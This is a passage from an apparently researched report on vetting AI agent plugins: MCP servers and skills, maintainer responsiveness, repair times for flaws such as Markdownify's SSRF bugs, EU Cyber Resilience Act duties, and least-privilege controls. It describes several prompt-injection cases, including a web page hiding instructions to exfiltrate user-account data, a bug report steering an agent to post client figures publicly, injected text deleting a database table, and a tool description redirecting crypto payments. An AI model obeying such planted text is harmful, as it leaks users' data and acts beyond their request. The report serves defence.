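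All six properties together have little predictive power. The model's pseudo-R-squared is only 0.050, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing from the average) to 1 (a perfect fit). Without adjusting for size and age, Kraishan found no correlation between stars and the number of findings.

Kraishan also sorted the servers into ten equal groups by stars. High-severity findings were least common in the most popular group, at 7.5%, and most common in the second-lowest, at 18.6%. The peak probably comes from the order in which tied servers happened to be listed. About half of the servers (7,156) had no stars, so the second-lowest group and the groups on either side of it must have consisted entirely of servers with none. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest group had enough visibility to attract users but not enough to attract scrutiny.

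### Why recent maintenance seemed to make no difference

The census does not show that maintenance is unimportant, because it looked for patterns in the current code and did not measure whether known flaws went unrepaired or servers were attacked. Of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding, 1,373 had settings that may let strangers use the server over a network without signing in. Developers often copy such settings from a template on the first day, and the settings may remain through years of diligent work on other parts of the code. False alarms also tend to hide any real difference between the groups.

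There were also few neglected servers to compare. The official registry was only eleven months old, and the median repository had been updated 16 days before Kraishan collected the data. Servers updated within 180 days had 1.04 times the odds of a serious weakness compared with the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.41. The width of that interval implies that only about 450 of the 14,353 servers, or 3%, had gone longer without an update. With so few, maintained servers could plausibly have 20% lower odds of a serious weakness, or 40% higher. Another 2,548 servers were never scanned because their repositories no longer existed, and these presumably included some of the most neglected.

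Zahan and Williams' npm data, by contrast, included many neglected projects, with 86.7% of packages scoring 0 on the Maintained check. The outcome measure also included known flaws in dependencies, which accumulate when nobody installs updates. In this data, maintenance was associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. The two studies are compatible if maintenance mainly prevents old flaws from accumulating and does little about insecure settings that were there from the start.

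In the census, some signs of neglect were associated with high-severity findings. Archived repositories had 1.52 times the odds of such a finding, although the interval nearly includes 1. Outdated technology was a much stronger signal. Among 308 servers that still offered connections through SSE, a method the protocol's maintainers have since replaced, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using the newer method. A reviewer can see which method a remote server uses in its registry entry.

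Holzbauer and colleagues took repositories containing skills that two scanners had flagged and compared them with 1,500 random repositories from the same mix of marketplaces. The flagged repositories showed no distinctive pattern in size, age, activity, popularity or open issues. Of the flagged group, 43.4% had no stars, but 47.4% had been updated in the past week.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of the flagged skills turned out to be harmless in context, and harmless repositories should resemble random ones. The 15 cases that still looked suspicious after closer inspection are more informative. They averaged 41.1 on a combined score for activity, popularity and similar features, against 42.9 for all the flagged cases. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that an active or popular repository is less likely to contain a malicious skill.

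### Plugins with one maintainer

If a plugin has only one maintainer, nobody can take over when that person falls ill, changes jobs or loses interest, and nobody else reads the changes before release. According to Zahan and colleagues, Scorecard treats its code-review check as not applicable to such projects, so the lack of a second reader may not lower the project's total score. Sole maintainers are also easier to wear down. The attacks on event-stream and xz-utils both succeeded because one person was tired of the work and welcomed help from a stranger.

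The contributor count on a GitHub page can hide a project's dependence on one maintainer. A project may list 30 contributors even if 29 of them only corrected a spelling mistake. A better measure is the share of the past year's commits made by the most active contributor. If that person made nearly all of them, the project depends on one maintainer. Scorecard checks whether a project has contributors from at least two organizations, but gives this check little weight in the total score.

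A project with more people isn't necessarily safer. Zahan and colleagues cite earlier research that found more vulnerabilities in projects with more developers, and everyone with release rights has an account that an attacker could steal. The clearest benefit of having more people is that they can review each other's code. In Zahan and Williams' data, the number of contributors and the amount of code review had a correlation of 0.61, the strongest between any two of the security practices and project characteristics they compared.

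A company that wants to use a one-person plugin can prepare for the maintainer's absence. Guo and colleagues found that most MCP servers are small, so an employee could often keep a copy of the code and repair it. Before installing the email plugin, the company might name that employee and choose an alternative plugin in case the repair is too difficult. If it can do neither, it should expect to have to remove the plugin at short notice.

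### What activity can show

The best sign of a responsive maintainer is a recent, specific answer to a user's bug report, followed by a change to the code. It shows that the maintainer reads reports, understands the code and can still publish a repair. If a plugin has too few users to have any bug reports, a reviewer can ask the maintainer, for instance, how to report a vulnerability privately. A useful answer within a week or two is better evidence of a responsive maintainer than many automated commits.

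Activity also tends to continue for a while. Tsakpinis and colleagues used the history of 3,220 repositories behind the most important Python packages to forecast whether maintenance would be low, moderate or high one to six months later. Their best forecasts were right more than 95% of the time. Small plugins are probably less predictable, since many depend on one person's spare time. Even the Python forecasts reached only six months ahead, so a reviewer should repeat the check at least every six months.

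A lack of recent commits is harder to interpret. A skill that consists of one page of instructions for formatting a report may be finished, so a year without commits needn't count against it. But the email plugin relies on other people's packages and on a mail service whose rules change. If nobody has updated it for a year, it probably contains dependencies with known flaws, and a reviewer should check for those before approving it.

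Activity doesn't show that a maintainer is honest. Jia Tan contributed to xz-utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor, and would have done well on every signal in this section. A sudden burst of activity after months of quiet can be a bad sign, since it may come from someone with stolen credentials or a new owner. The reviewer should then check whether the list of people who can release the plugin has changed.

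## How maintainers handle and fix vulnerabilities

An active maintainer may still handle security badly. The best evidence is how the maintainer handled the last reported flaw, including how long the repair took, whether it worked and when users could install it. Many plugins have no such history, often because nobody has looked for flaws in them. For others, a reviewer may find only one or two cases.

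In the usual process, called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the maintainer releases a fixed version along with an advisory. If the maintainer does nothing, the finder usually publishes the flaw anyway after an embargo, often 90 days, so that users can protect themselves.

| Step | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | A `SECURITY.md` file or a private reporting form in the repository | A maintainer can copy a policy from a template and never check the mailbox |
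| Acknowledgement | Dates in old reports, or the memory of people who found earlier flaws | Most private exchanges leave no public trace |
| Fix | The commit that the advisory links to | It may block the reported attack but not a close variant |
| Test | A regression test, which repeats the attack to check that it still fails | It may cover only the example in the report |
| Advisory | The repository's own advisories and the public databases | Databases go out of date and contradict each other |
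| Release | Version numbers and dates in the package store | A fix can sit in the repository unreleased |
| Installation | The version on each user's machine | Nothing there changes until someone updates it |

### A repair that didn't hold

Markdownify is an MCP server that converts web pages, PDFs and other files into Markdown, a plain-text format that language models read easily. When a user asks for a web page, the agent passes the address to the server, which fetches it. Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found that the server would fetch any address, including those inside the user's network. This type of flaw, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), lets an attacker make a program request something the attacker can't reach directly, such as an internal administration page.

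The attacker can give the agent instructions through a web page, without having access to the agent itself. Snyk's advisory, *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), includes a sample page with a hidden paragraph telling any agent that reads it to convert a file listing the computer's user accounts and send the result to the attacker without asking the user for approval.

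Snyk published the advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-5276, on May 28, 2025. The copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, gives a severity of 7.4 out of 10 and credits Onitza-Klugman with finding the flaw. It doesn't include the date Snyk first contacted the maintainer, so a reviewer can't calculate the response time from it, but can ask Onitza-Klugman how the maintainer responded.

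*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair. The new code accepted only ordinary web addresses and rejected private IP addresses, which machines use on internal networks. A user later commented that the check was minimal and had all the weaknesses of the outside project it relied on.

The user was right. In December 2025, 198 days after the first advisory, Snyk published another for CVE-2025-65512, a way around the fix. According to the finders' *markdownify mcp Report*, the check examined the text of an address without looking up which machine it led to. The check also didn't run again if a website redirected the server elsewhere.

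A regression test that only repeated Snyk's original attack could have passed while both gaps remained. Reviewers should therefore look for tests that cover several variants of the attack and every tool the advisory mentions, which here were the converters for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube. If no reviewer can read the tests, the maintainer should be able to explain in a few sentences what they cover.

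Padilla found the same type of flaw in another server, epwforge, which was fixed by allowing requests only to a list of approved sites. This is usually safer than blocking a list of forbidden addresses, because the server rejects anything its author didn't think of. But Markdownify is meant to convert any web page, so it can't use a short list of approved sites. A company that needs Markdownify could run it in a container with no route to the internal network, so that another gap in the check would expose much less.

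### From the repository to the user's machine

Snyk wrote in the May advisory that a fix was in the main branch of the GitHub repository but that the maintainer had not yet published it. An early copy of Snyk's package listing, *mcp-markdownify-server vulnerabilities*, shows that around June npm still offered only version 0.0.1, from February 19. Anyone who installed the server from npm at that time got code without the fix.

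The CVE record now lists 1.0.0 as the first fixed version. Its Spanish translation still describes every version as vulnerable, which was presumably the original wording.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed two critical flaws in version 2025.12.17 of its server for the version-control program Git. One flaw let attackers run commands, and the other let them reach files outside the permitted folder. Users can tell whether a machine has the fixes by checking the server's version number.

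Vulnerability databases list different affected versions for the bypass of Markdownify's fix. *CVE-2025-65512* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 0.0.2 as vulnerable, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-50494* (2025) recommends updating to 0.0.3. But Snyk's listing for version 1.1.0 includes the flaw and gives no fixed version. One of the databases may be out of date.

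Another Markdownify flaw, CVE-2025-58358, lets attackers run commands on the user's machine. GitLab's advisory database links to a commit and to an advisory in the project's own repository. The project's advisory is a good sign because it means the maintainer published a warning where users would look. But in its listing for version 1.0.0, Snyk describes the fix as unpublished.

A reviewer can settle such conflicts by checking the code. In a copy of the repository, `git tag --contains <commit>` lists the tagged releases that include the repair. The command `npm pack` downloads the package that npm users receive, so the reviewer can look for the repaired lines there. If no database links to a repair commit, a programmer can check whether the latest code still has the gaps the finders described.

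Commits can be frequent even when releases are rare. In November 2026, Enterprise DNA's directory of MCP servers listed Markdownify with about 3,000 stars and a code change within the past week, but no release in the past 90 days. It scored 0 out of 20 for replies to issues. A reviewer who looked only at recent commits would have judged the project too favorably.

A release that fixes a vulnerability protects only the people who install it. A company that pins a plugin to an exact version has to update the pin deliberately, and the command `npm ls` shows which version a project has installed. The operator of a remote server can fix it for all users at once. Someone who copied a skill from another person's repository may never hear that the original was fixed.

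Security policies often list the versions that still receive fixes. If a maintainer fixes only the newest version, a company using an older one must accept every other change made since that version to get the fix, and may have to review the plugin again under time pressure.

### How long repairs take

Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. They found 35 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which they searched in February 2026, and 18 more in GitHub issues for 100 MCP servers selected mainly by star count. A reviewer who searched only the national database would have missed those 18, about a third of the total.

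He, Patel and Wang searched CVE records for the same period and accepted only 24, of which 11 were in servers. The two teams used different criteria, but the gap between 35 and 11 shows how uncertain even a simple count is. Many of the records He, Patel and Wang used gave only a year, so fix times cannot be calculated from them.

Shi and colleagues sorted the 53 cases by how the maintainer reacted.

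| Maintainer's reaction | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Repaired as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Replied but did not repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not reply | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers had replied about nine of the 12 unrepaired flaws, so a reply doesn't guarantee a repair. The 41 repairs took an average of 37.3 days. The 12 unrepaired flaws had been open for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, and the maintainers may have fixed some of them since.

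Most of these repairs changed more than one line of code, and the average repair changed 203.6 lines in 3.3 files. In 43 of the 53 cases, the server didn't properly check input before passing it to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. To fix that kind of flaw, a maintainer has to find every route the input can take.

Four of the 41 repairs, or 9.8%, left the flaw exploitable. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 23%. Even a 3% rate would justify reading the fix for a serious flaw before relying on it.

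### Why the 37-day average is too low

The 37.3-day average includes only finished repairs, so it leaves out the flaws that maintainers were slowest to fix. A maintainer who fixed one flaw in a day and ignored nine others would have an average fix time of one day.

A better estimate also counts the time that unrepaired flaws have been open. It divides the total number of days that all the flaws were open by the number of repairs:

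(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) ÷ 41 = (1,529.3 + 1,107.6) ÷ 41 ≈ 64 days

This estimate assumes that an open flaw has the same chance of repair each day, however long it has been open. The data contain 41 repairs in 2,636.9 days of exposure, which is a repair rate of about 1.6% per day. The average wait is 1 divided by that rate, or about 64 days. At this rate, maintainers would fix half of all flaws within about 45 days and three quarters within about 90. Because the sample is small, the true average could be roughly 50 to 90 days.

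The repair rate probably isn't constant. Maintainers may fix most flaws within a few weeks and never fix the rest, in which case 64 days is too low and no average describes the situation well. A researcher with the dates of each case could draw a Kaplan-Meier curve, which shows the share of flaws still open after any number of days without assuming a constant rate, but Shi and colleagues give only the averages.

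Failed repairs also make the estimate too low. Four repairs left the flaw exploitable. If they don't count, the same 2,636.9 days divided by 37 repairs gives 71 days, and the real figure would be higher because those four flaws stayed open longer than recorded.

Shi and colleagues measured the time from the first public report of a flaw to the commit that repairs it, which isn't the same as the time users were at risk. A maintainer who worked on a private report for 80 days and then published the repair and the advisory together would have a fix time of zero. The measure also leaves out the wait for a release, which lasted at least several weeks for Markdownify's npm users.

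### Judging one maintainer from a few cases

The same method works for a single plugin. For each known flaw, the reviewer records the dates of the first public report, the commit that fixed it and the first release containing the fix. For npm packages, `npm view <package> time` lists the release dates. The reviewer can compare commit dates with the 64-day estimate, but release dates are more relevant to users.

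Suppose the email plugin has had three flaws. The maintainer fixed one in 10 days and another in 20, and the last has been open for 90. The better estimate of the average repair time is (10 + 20 + 90) ÷ 2 = 60 days, rather than the 15-day average of the finished repairs. With only two finished repairs, the plausible range for that average is about three weeks to 16 months. The reviewer can reasonably conclude that the maintainer sometimes fixes flaws quickly and has left one open for three months, but can't predict how long the next repair will take.

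A single quick repair can be even more misleading. An assessor can allow for this by averaging in an imaginary repair that took 64 days, the estimate for MCP servers in general. A maintainer who has fixed one flaw in two days then gets an estimate of (2 + 64) ÷ 2 = 33 days instead of 2. How much weight to give the imaginary repair is a matter of judgment, but it matters less as real repairs accumulate.

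If a maintainer has never fixed a known flaw, the formula would divide by zero, so the reviewer should instead record how long the flaws have been open. If one has been open for 90 days, an average fix time below about 30 days is unlikely, again assuming a constant repair rate. If a plugin has no known flaws, the reviewer can't estimate a fix time and has to rely on the security policy and on how the maintainer answers questions.

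### What happened when one researcher reported 68 flaws

Vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws that somebody chose to publish. Padilla's 2026 study instead covers 68 flaws that a single researcher reported to maintainers over about ten weeks, mainly through GitHub's private advisories. If a project didn't accept private reports, Padilla used its public issue page.

Most recipients were individual developers, and many had no `SECURITY.md` file or security contact. Padilla describes responses ranging from a fix within 24 hours to weeks of silence. Some maintainers had abandoned the repository while the server was still running. Padilla gives no response rates or fix times because many of the 90-day embargoes had not ended, so the account doesn't show how common each response was.

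Padilla also found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers that answered a scan on July 21 no longer answered on July 24. Many of these were probably temporary, such as test versions that a hosting service deletes automatically or programs on a developer's laptop.

When a vulnerable server goes offline, its owner may have only moved it, and the same code can reappear at a new address with the same flaw. Servers with a critical rating were also less likely to go offline, with 9 of 41 (22%) gone after three days, compared with 43% of the others. A reviewer should accept a commit, a new release or a successful retest as evidence of repair, but not a dead link.

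### Whether volunteers can keep up

Padilla's scanner runs a fixed set of tests, and it let one person send 68 reports in ten weeks. AI models can also read source code and look for flaws that no standard test covers, so the number of reports will probably keep growing. For each report, a maintainer has to understand the problem, write and test a fix, and publish a release.

False reports take up maintainers' time too. In Kraishan's census of MCP servers, nearly half of the scanner findings checked by hand were false alarms. Padilla confirmed each flaw before reporting it, but someone who forwards raw scanner output leaves that work to the maintainer. AI can help by drafting repairs and tests, but maintainers still have to check the result, which is easy to get wrong, as the four failed repairs in Shi and colleagues' data show.

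Neither study shows whether volunteers are falling behind, because that would require counting reports and repairs in the same projects over time. For a single plugin, a reviewer can count how many public security reports users opened in the past six months and how many the maintainer resolved. If users opened many more than the maintainer resolved, the next report will probably take longer to resolve than the past average.

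While a flaw remains open, users can turn off the vulnerable tool, cut off its access to sensitive systems or remove the plugin. Shi and colleagues tested another stopgap, SpellSmith, which adds security warnings to a plugin's tool descriptions and makes the model reconsider each call. They tried 792 malicious prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without protection, 63.9% of the prompts led to at least one successful attack. With both measures, the rate was 0.13%, or one prompt. Having the model reconsider, without the added warnings, cut the rate to 3.2%.

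SpellSmith leaves the plugin's code unchanged, and the test covered only attacks that go through the model. SpellSmith would not stop someone who can send requests directly to an unprotected remote server. It could be useful for a week or two while a maintainer prepares a fix, but it isn't a reason to leave a known flaw in place.

### Voluntary standards and legal duties

The Best Practices badge from OpenSSF, the foundation behind Scorecard, sets a useful standard for response times. To earn it, a project must answer vulnerability reports within 14 days and fix flaws of medium or higher severity within 60 days of their becoming public. By the 64-day estimate, many MCP servers would miss the 60-day limit.

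Maintainers assess themselves for the bestpractices.dev badge, but they have to publish their answers, which a reviewer can check. For example, the entry for a server that connects agents to BookStack, a documentation program, points to the project's `SECURITY.md` file.

Some of this is becoming law in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold there. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting since September 11, 2026. A company that sells a plugin would normally count as a manufacturer.

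*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, so the 14-day limit doesn't restrict how long the manufacturer can take to fix the flaw.

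The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a single platform. The platform was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The reports aren't public, so a reviewer can't use them to check a company's record. Many serious flaws also never require a report. The CVE record for Markdownify's first flaw mentions only a demonstration of the attack, which would not meet the Act's definition of active exploitation.

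The duty to repair vulnerabilities begins later, on December 11, 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, and lasts for a product's support period. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products on the market before that date are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. The reporting duty has no such exemption and continues after support ends. A company may therefore have to report attacks on an old plugin that the Act does not require it to repair.

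Under the Act, an organization that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use, such as a foundation, counts as a steward and has lighter duties than a manufacturer. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives December 11, 2027 as the start date for stewards' duties. An individual who publishes a free plugin as a hobby is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and the Act doesn't require them to report or repair anything.

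Volunteers may still be affected. If a manufacturer traces an exploited flaw to an open-source component, it must file the report itself, but OpenSSF expects that it may ask the component's maintainers for information and help. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to tell maintainers about flaws they find in components and share any fixes they write, which could give volunteers some help they need. In June, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that 66% of practitioners were unready for the deadline and unaware of it, according to OpenSSF.

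For a commercial plugin, a reviewer should ask how long the support period lasts and who receives vulnerability reports. The user of a volunteer's plugin has no legal claim to repairs, so they have to plan how to get them. If a company builds a volunteer's email plugin into a product it sells in the EU, it must send the first warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack. By then, it should have a contact for the maintainer and an employee who can write a fix if the maintainer doesn't answer.

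## The permissions a plugin asks for and the access it gets

A slow repair does less harm if the vulnerable plugin has little access. Security engineers therefore follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. To apply it to a plugin, a reviewer has to distinguish the access the task needs, the access the author declares, the capabilities the code contains and the access the agent's environment allows.

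The access the email plugin needs, the access it requests, the access its code uses and the access it actually has could easily differ. Sorting mail requires reading messages and saving drafts. The author may ask for full control of the mailbox in the setup guide. The code may contain a function that deletes messages and another that opens a settings file on disk. If the plugin runs without a container, it can open every file the employee can.

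| Access | Evidence for an MCP server | Evidence for a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by the task | A list of the tasks, with the data and actions each requires | The same |
| Declared by the author | OAuth scopes, the setup guide and the tool list | The `allowed-tools` and `compatibility` fields at the top of `SKILL.md` |
| Contained in the code | The source code, including the environment variables it reads | The instructions, the scripts and every network address in the folder |
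| Allowed by the environment | The token's real permissions, the user account, the container and the firewall | The agent's permission settings and sandbox |

Only the last row limits what an attacker could do. It is also the one a company can change without the maintainer's help.

Reviewers should write the list of needs before reading the plugin's documentation, because many requests look reasonable once the author has explained them. An AI agent can draft the list, but a person should check it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench test, in which coding agents frequently left out permissions a task needed and added unnecessary ones.

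The same plugin can also need different access for different requests. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that analyzes code repositories and uploads a report. The upload is appropriate if the user asked to share the report, but excessive if the user only wanted a summary on the screen.

### Establishing access for an MCP server

A remote server that works with a user's account often requests access through OAuth. The user sees a consent screen listing scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail, and the server receives a token limited to the scopes the user approves. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth optional for remote servers and has local ones take their credentials from environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts.

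Many servers have no scopes to inspect because they don't use OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 2,428 of 7,973 live servers (30.45%) used OAuth. Others relied on fixed keys or had no sign-in. One company's customer database, meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records.

If a plugin uses a fixed token, the reviewer should check the token's permissions with the service that issued it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an agent that summarizes the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job requires two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which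 can restrict the agent to reading that one repository. The reviewer can quickly test a token's limits by trying something that should fail, such as changing a file with a token that should be read-only.

The server's tool list shows what the agent can ask the server to do. As Li and colleagues point out, the list doesn't cover the files and network addresses the server itself uses, so the reviewer also has to look at the code.

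Most MCP servers need a lot of access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to list the capabilities of 296 popular servers. Of those servers, 83.1% connected to the network, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them. Any of these capabilities is cause for alarm only if the task gives no reason for it.

The clearest evidence of excessive requests comes from database servers. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the access that 254 servers' setup instructions requested with the operations in their code. It sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven servers requested unrestricted access, although 31 of them only read and added records. One server's instructions recommended a superuser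 account to read three tables.

Ma and colleagues also showed what the extra access allows. They connected an agent to a server meant only for reports, using a database account with administrator rights. Malicious text in the agent's context led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, which the account's permissions allowed. The comparison behind the 81.5% figure can't detect queries that users configure later, so some of the requests may have been justified.

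### What a skill's `allowed-tools` field does

Agent Skills defines `allowed-tools` as an optional, experimental list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". According to Claude Code's documentation, the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user while the skill is active, and every other tool remains available, despite what the name suggests. An author who lists the shell therefore removes the safeguard of user approval for shell commands.

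*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI also uses the field for pre-approval. The CLI's documentation includes an image-conversion skill that can pre-approve the shell, so anyone accepting that declaration should also read the script. For a skill stored in a project's repository, Claude Code applies the field as soon as the user agrees to trust the folder.

The safeguard that the field removes is fairly weak. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly every request may not notice a harmful one.

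To restrict a skill in Claude Code, the user or the company has to add deny rules to the agent's settings. Claude Code enforces these rules itself and doesn't rely on the model to obey them. A rule that names the shell tool, `Bash`, hides it from the model. A narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)` blocks one command for deleting files, but a Python script could still delete them. A skill's `disallowed-tools` field also removes tools while the agent handles the current request, but the skill's author writes that field, so it doesn't protect against a malicious author.

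A skill may need tools even if its `allowed-tools` field is empty. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found that 63 of the 163 skills in a library for researchers declared no tools. Of the other 100, 94 listed the shell, which can run almost any program on the machine. The `compatibility` field may include a skill's need for internet access, but it is free text, so no product can enforce it reliably.

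The reviewer therefore has to read the whole folder and search it for web addresses, shell commands, environment variables and the names of credential files. In Claude Code, a skill can also contain commands that run before the model reads its text. Each is written as an exclamation mark followed by the command in backticks. A company can turn these commands off with the setting `disableSkillShellExecution`.

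A search like this will find some undeclared access that is harmless. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill that declared two capabilities, downloading pages from one website and reading them from a temporary folder. An automated check found that it also wrote to that folder, which it had to do before it could read anything there. A search can also miss access that is deliberately hidden. Bühler and colleagues show a malicious maps server that builds an attacker's network address from a list of numbers, so the address never appears in the code.

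### What skills declare and what they can do

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of what skills declare with what they can do. They scanned 6,309 skills (3,947 on SkillsMP and 2,362 on ClawHub) from 2,392 publishers in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody used. An AI model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do.

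| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Use the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

These capabilities were far more common than signs of malice. The scan flagged 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious. Four in five of the skills with the most serious exposure were not flagged, so a marketplace that screens only for malice would pass them.

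Of the 6,061 skills whose header the scanner could read, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared those lists with the skills' contents and found that 457 (59%) left out something the skill could do and 304 (39%) included something it had no use for; 157 lists did both. The other 166 (22%) matched. Authors most often left out the shell and the network. The comparison excluded credentials and environment variables because the tools field cannot express them.

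This is the reverse of the usual problem on Android, where studies found that developers typically requested more permissions than their apps needed. Android enforced its permissions, so an app couldn't use the camera if its developer forgot to request it, but the app still worked if the developer requested too much. A skill can use the shell even if its author leaves it off the list, so the author has little reason to keep the list complete.

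An "understated" list is therefore often less worrying than the term suggests. Because the field only skips prompts, an author who leaves out the shell keeps the prompt for the most dangerous tool, which may be the careful choice. The 304 lists with unneeded tools are more concerning, since they remove prompts for no benefit. A reviewer should treat a short list as incomplete information and check the skill itself, without assuming the author meant to hide something.

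Tool lists were also understated far more often on ClawHub (88%) than on SkillsMP (31%), although a larger share of ClawHub skills declared tools at all (17.7%, compared with 9.9%). ClawHub therefore accounts for about three quarters of the understated lists, and the overall figure of 59% describes neither marketplace well. Pandey and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the ClawHub sample had more skills with serious capabilities, so there was more to leave out.

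The exact percentages may be unreliable. An AI model inferred the capabilities, and the researchers had no independent answers to check them against. When they rescanned 89 skills, 16% of the verdicts on whether a skill was malicious changed. One publisher contributed 266 of the skills. Pandey and two of the coauthors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner and hasn't released the underlying data.

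Running the skills did little to show how many of them use the shell. The researchers ran all but three in a sandbox and recorded shell use for 518, or about one in 12, although half of all the skills appeared capable of it. Some gap is expected because a single session exercises only part of a skill. But the count may show only how the test agent behaved in one batch. The sandbox also recorded reads of environment variables for exactly 518 skills, and the researchers had used a different AI model to analyze a batch of exactly 518. In a smaller group with control runs, shell use and environment variable reads both appeared in every control run.

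The capability shares are still a rough guide to what skills could do, but they poorly reflect what skills usually do. A reviewer can't infer anything about an individual skill from them.

### How harmless plugins combine into a leak

Plugins that are safe enough on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose an employee's agent has three plugins, none of them malicious. One reads the company's client spreadsheets, another reads bug reports that anyone can submit, and the third posts messages in a chat channel that customers can see.

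The employee asks the agent to summarize the day's bug reports and post the summary in the channel. One report contains a line saying that every summary must include the latest client figures. If the model follows this instruction, the agent opens the spreadsheet with the first plugin and posts the figures with the third. The attacker, a customer, reads them there. Each plugin has worked as intended, and a separate review of each would have found nothing wrong. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this a parasitic toolchain attack.

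A leak of this kind requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. Some plugins supply two of the three:

| Plugin | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client spreadsheets | Yes | No | No |
| Public bug reports | No | Yes | No |
| Customer chat | No | No | Yes |
| Email, with read and draft access only | Yes | Yes | No |
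| Web reader that opens any address | No | Yes | Yes |

The web reader can send data out because a web address can carry text. If the agent opens an attacker's address with a client's name added to the end, the attacker's machine receives the name. The email plugin and the web reader together are therefore enough to cause a leak. Before admitting a plugin, the reviewer should add it to a table of everything the agent already has and check whether all three columns contain a "yes".

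A single skill can also supply all three. Pandey and colleagues found the full combination in 628 skills, about 10% of their sample, and access to both credentials and the network in 397. They didn't observe any data leaking through these combinations. They suggest that marketplaces review these skills manually, since there are few enough for this to be practical.

The Agents Rule of Two, which Parkinson and colleagues adopt, allows an agent at most two of the three properties in one session. Turning off a plugin partway through doesn't help, because what the agent has already read stays in its context. The employee would have to start a new session to post in the chat. If a task needs all three properties, the company can limit where data may go, for example by letting the web reader open only a few approved sites.

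Parkinson and colleagues also propose giving agents a budget for extra access and raising the price as they approach the forbidden combination of three properties. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − the share of those properties the agent already holds). It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses to grant the third. They haven't tested whether agents would respond to such prices.

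### Enforcing limits

The table assumes that the plugins are honest. A malicious local plugin can bypass the agent's tools, so something outside the plugin has to enforce the limits. The agent's own checks may not be enough. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as their input processing, so an attacker who took over the input processing could probably bypass the controls.

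Researchers have tested several ways to add limits.

| Proposal | What it limits | Measured result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | An MCP server's files, environment variables and network addresses | Stopped 8 of 14 test attacks, and a ninth in part | 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at startup, under 1 millisecond per operation |
| SkillScope | Actions in a skill that the user's request doesn't call for | 88.56% fewer excessive actions | About 47,000 tokens of AI processing per skill |
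| MAP | The type of command a server sends to a database | Blocked every forbidden command tested | 28 microseconds per query, 13.6% lower median throughput |

AgentBound borrows from Android. Each server comes with a manifest listing the capabilities it needs and runs in a container that blocks everything else. The user then narrows each capability, for instance to one folder or one website. AgentBound stopped attacks that tried to open forbidden files, run forbidden commands or contact unapproved addresses. It couldn't stop a server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool was allowed to make payments.

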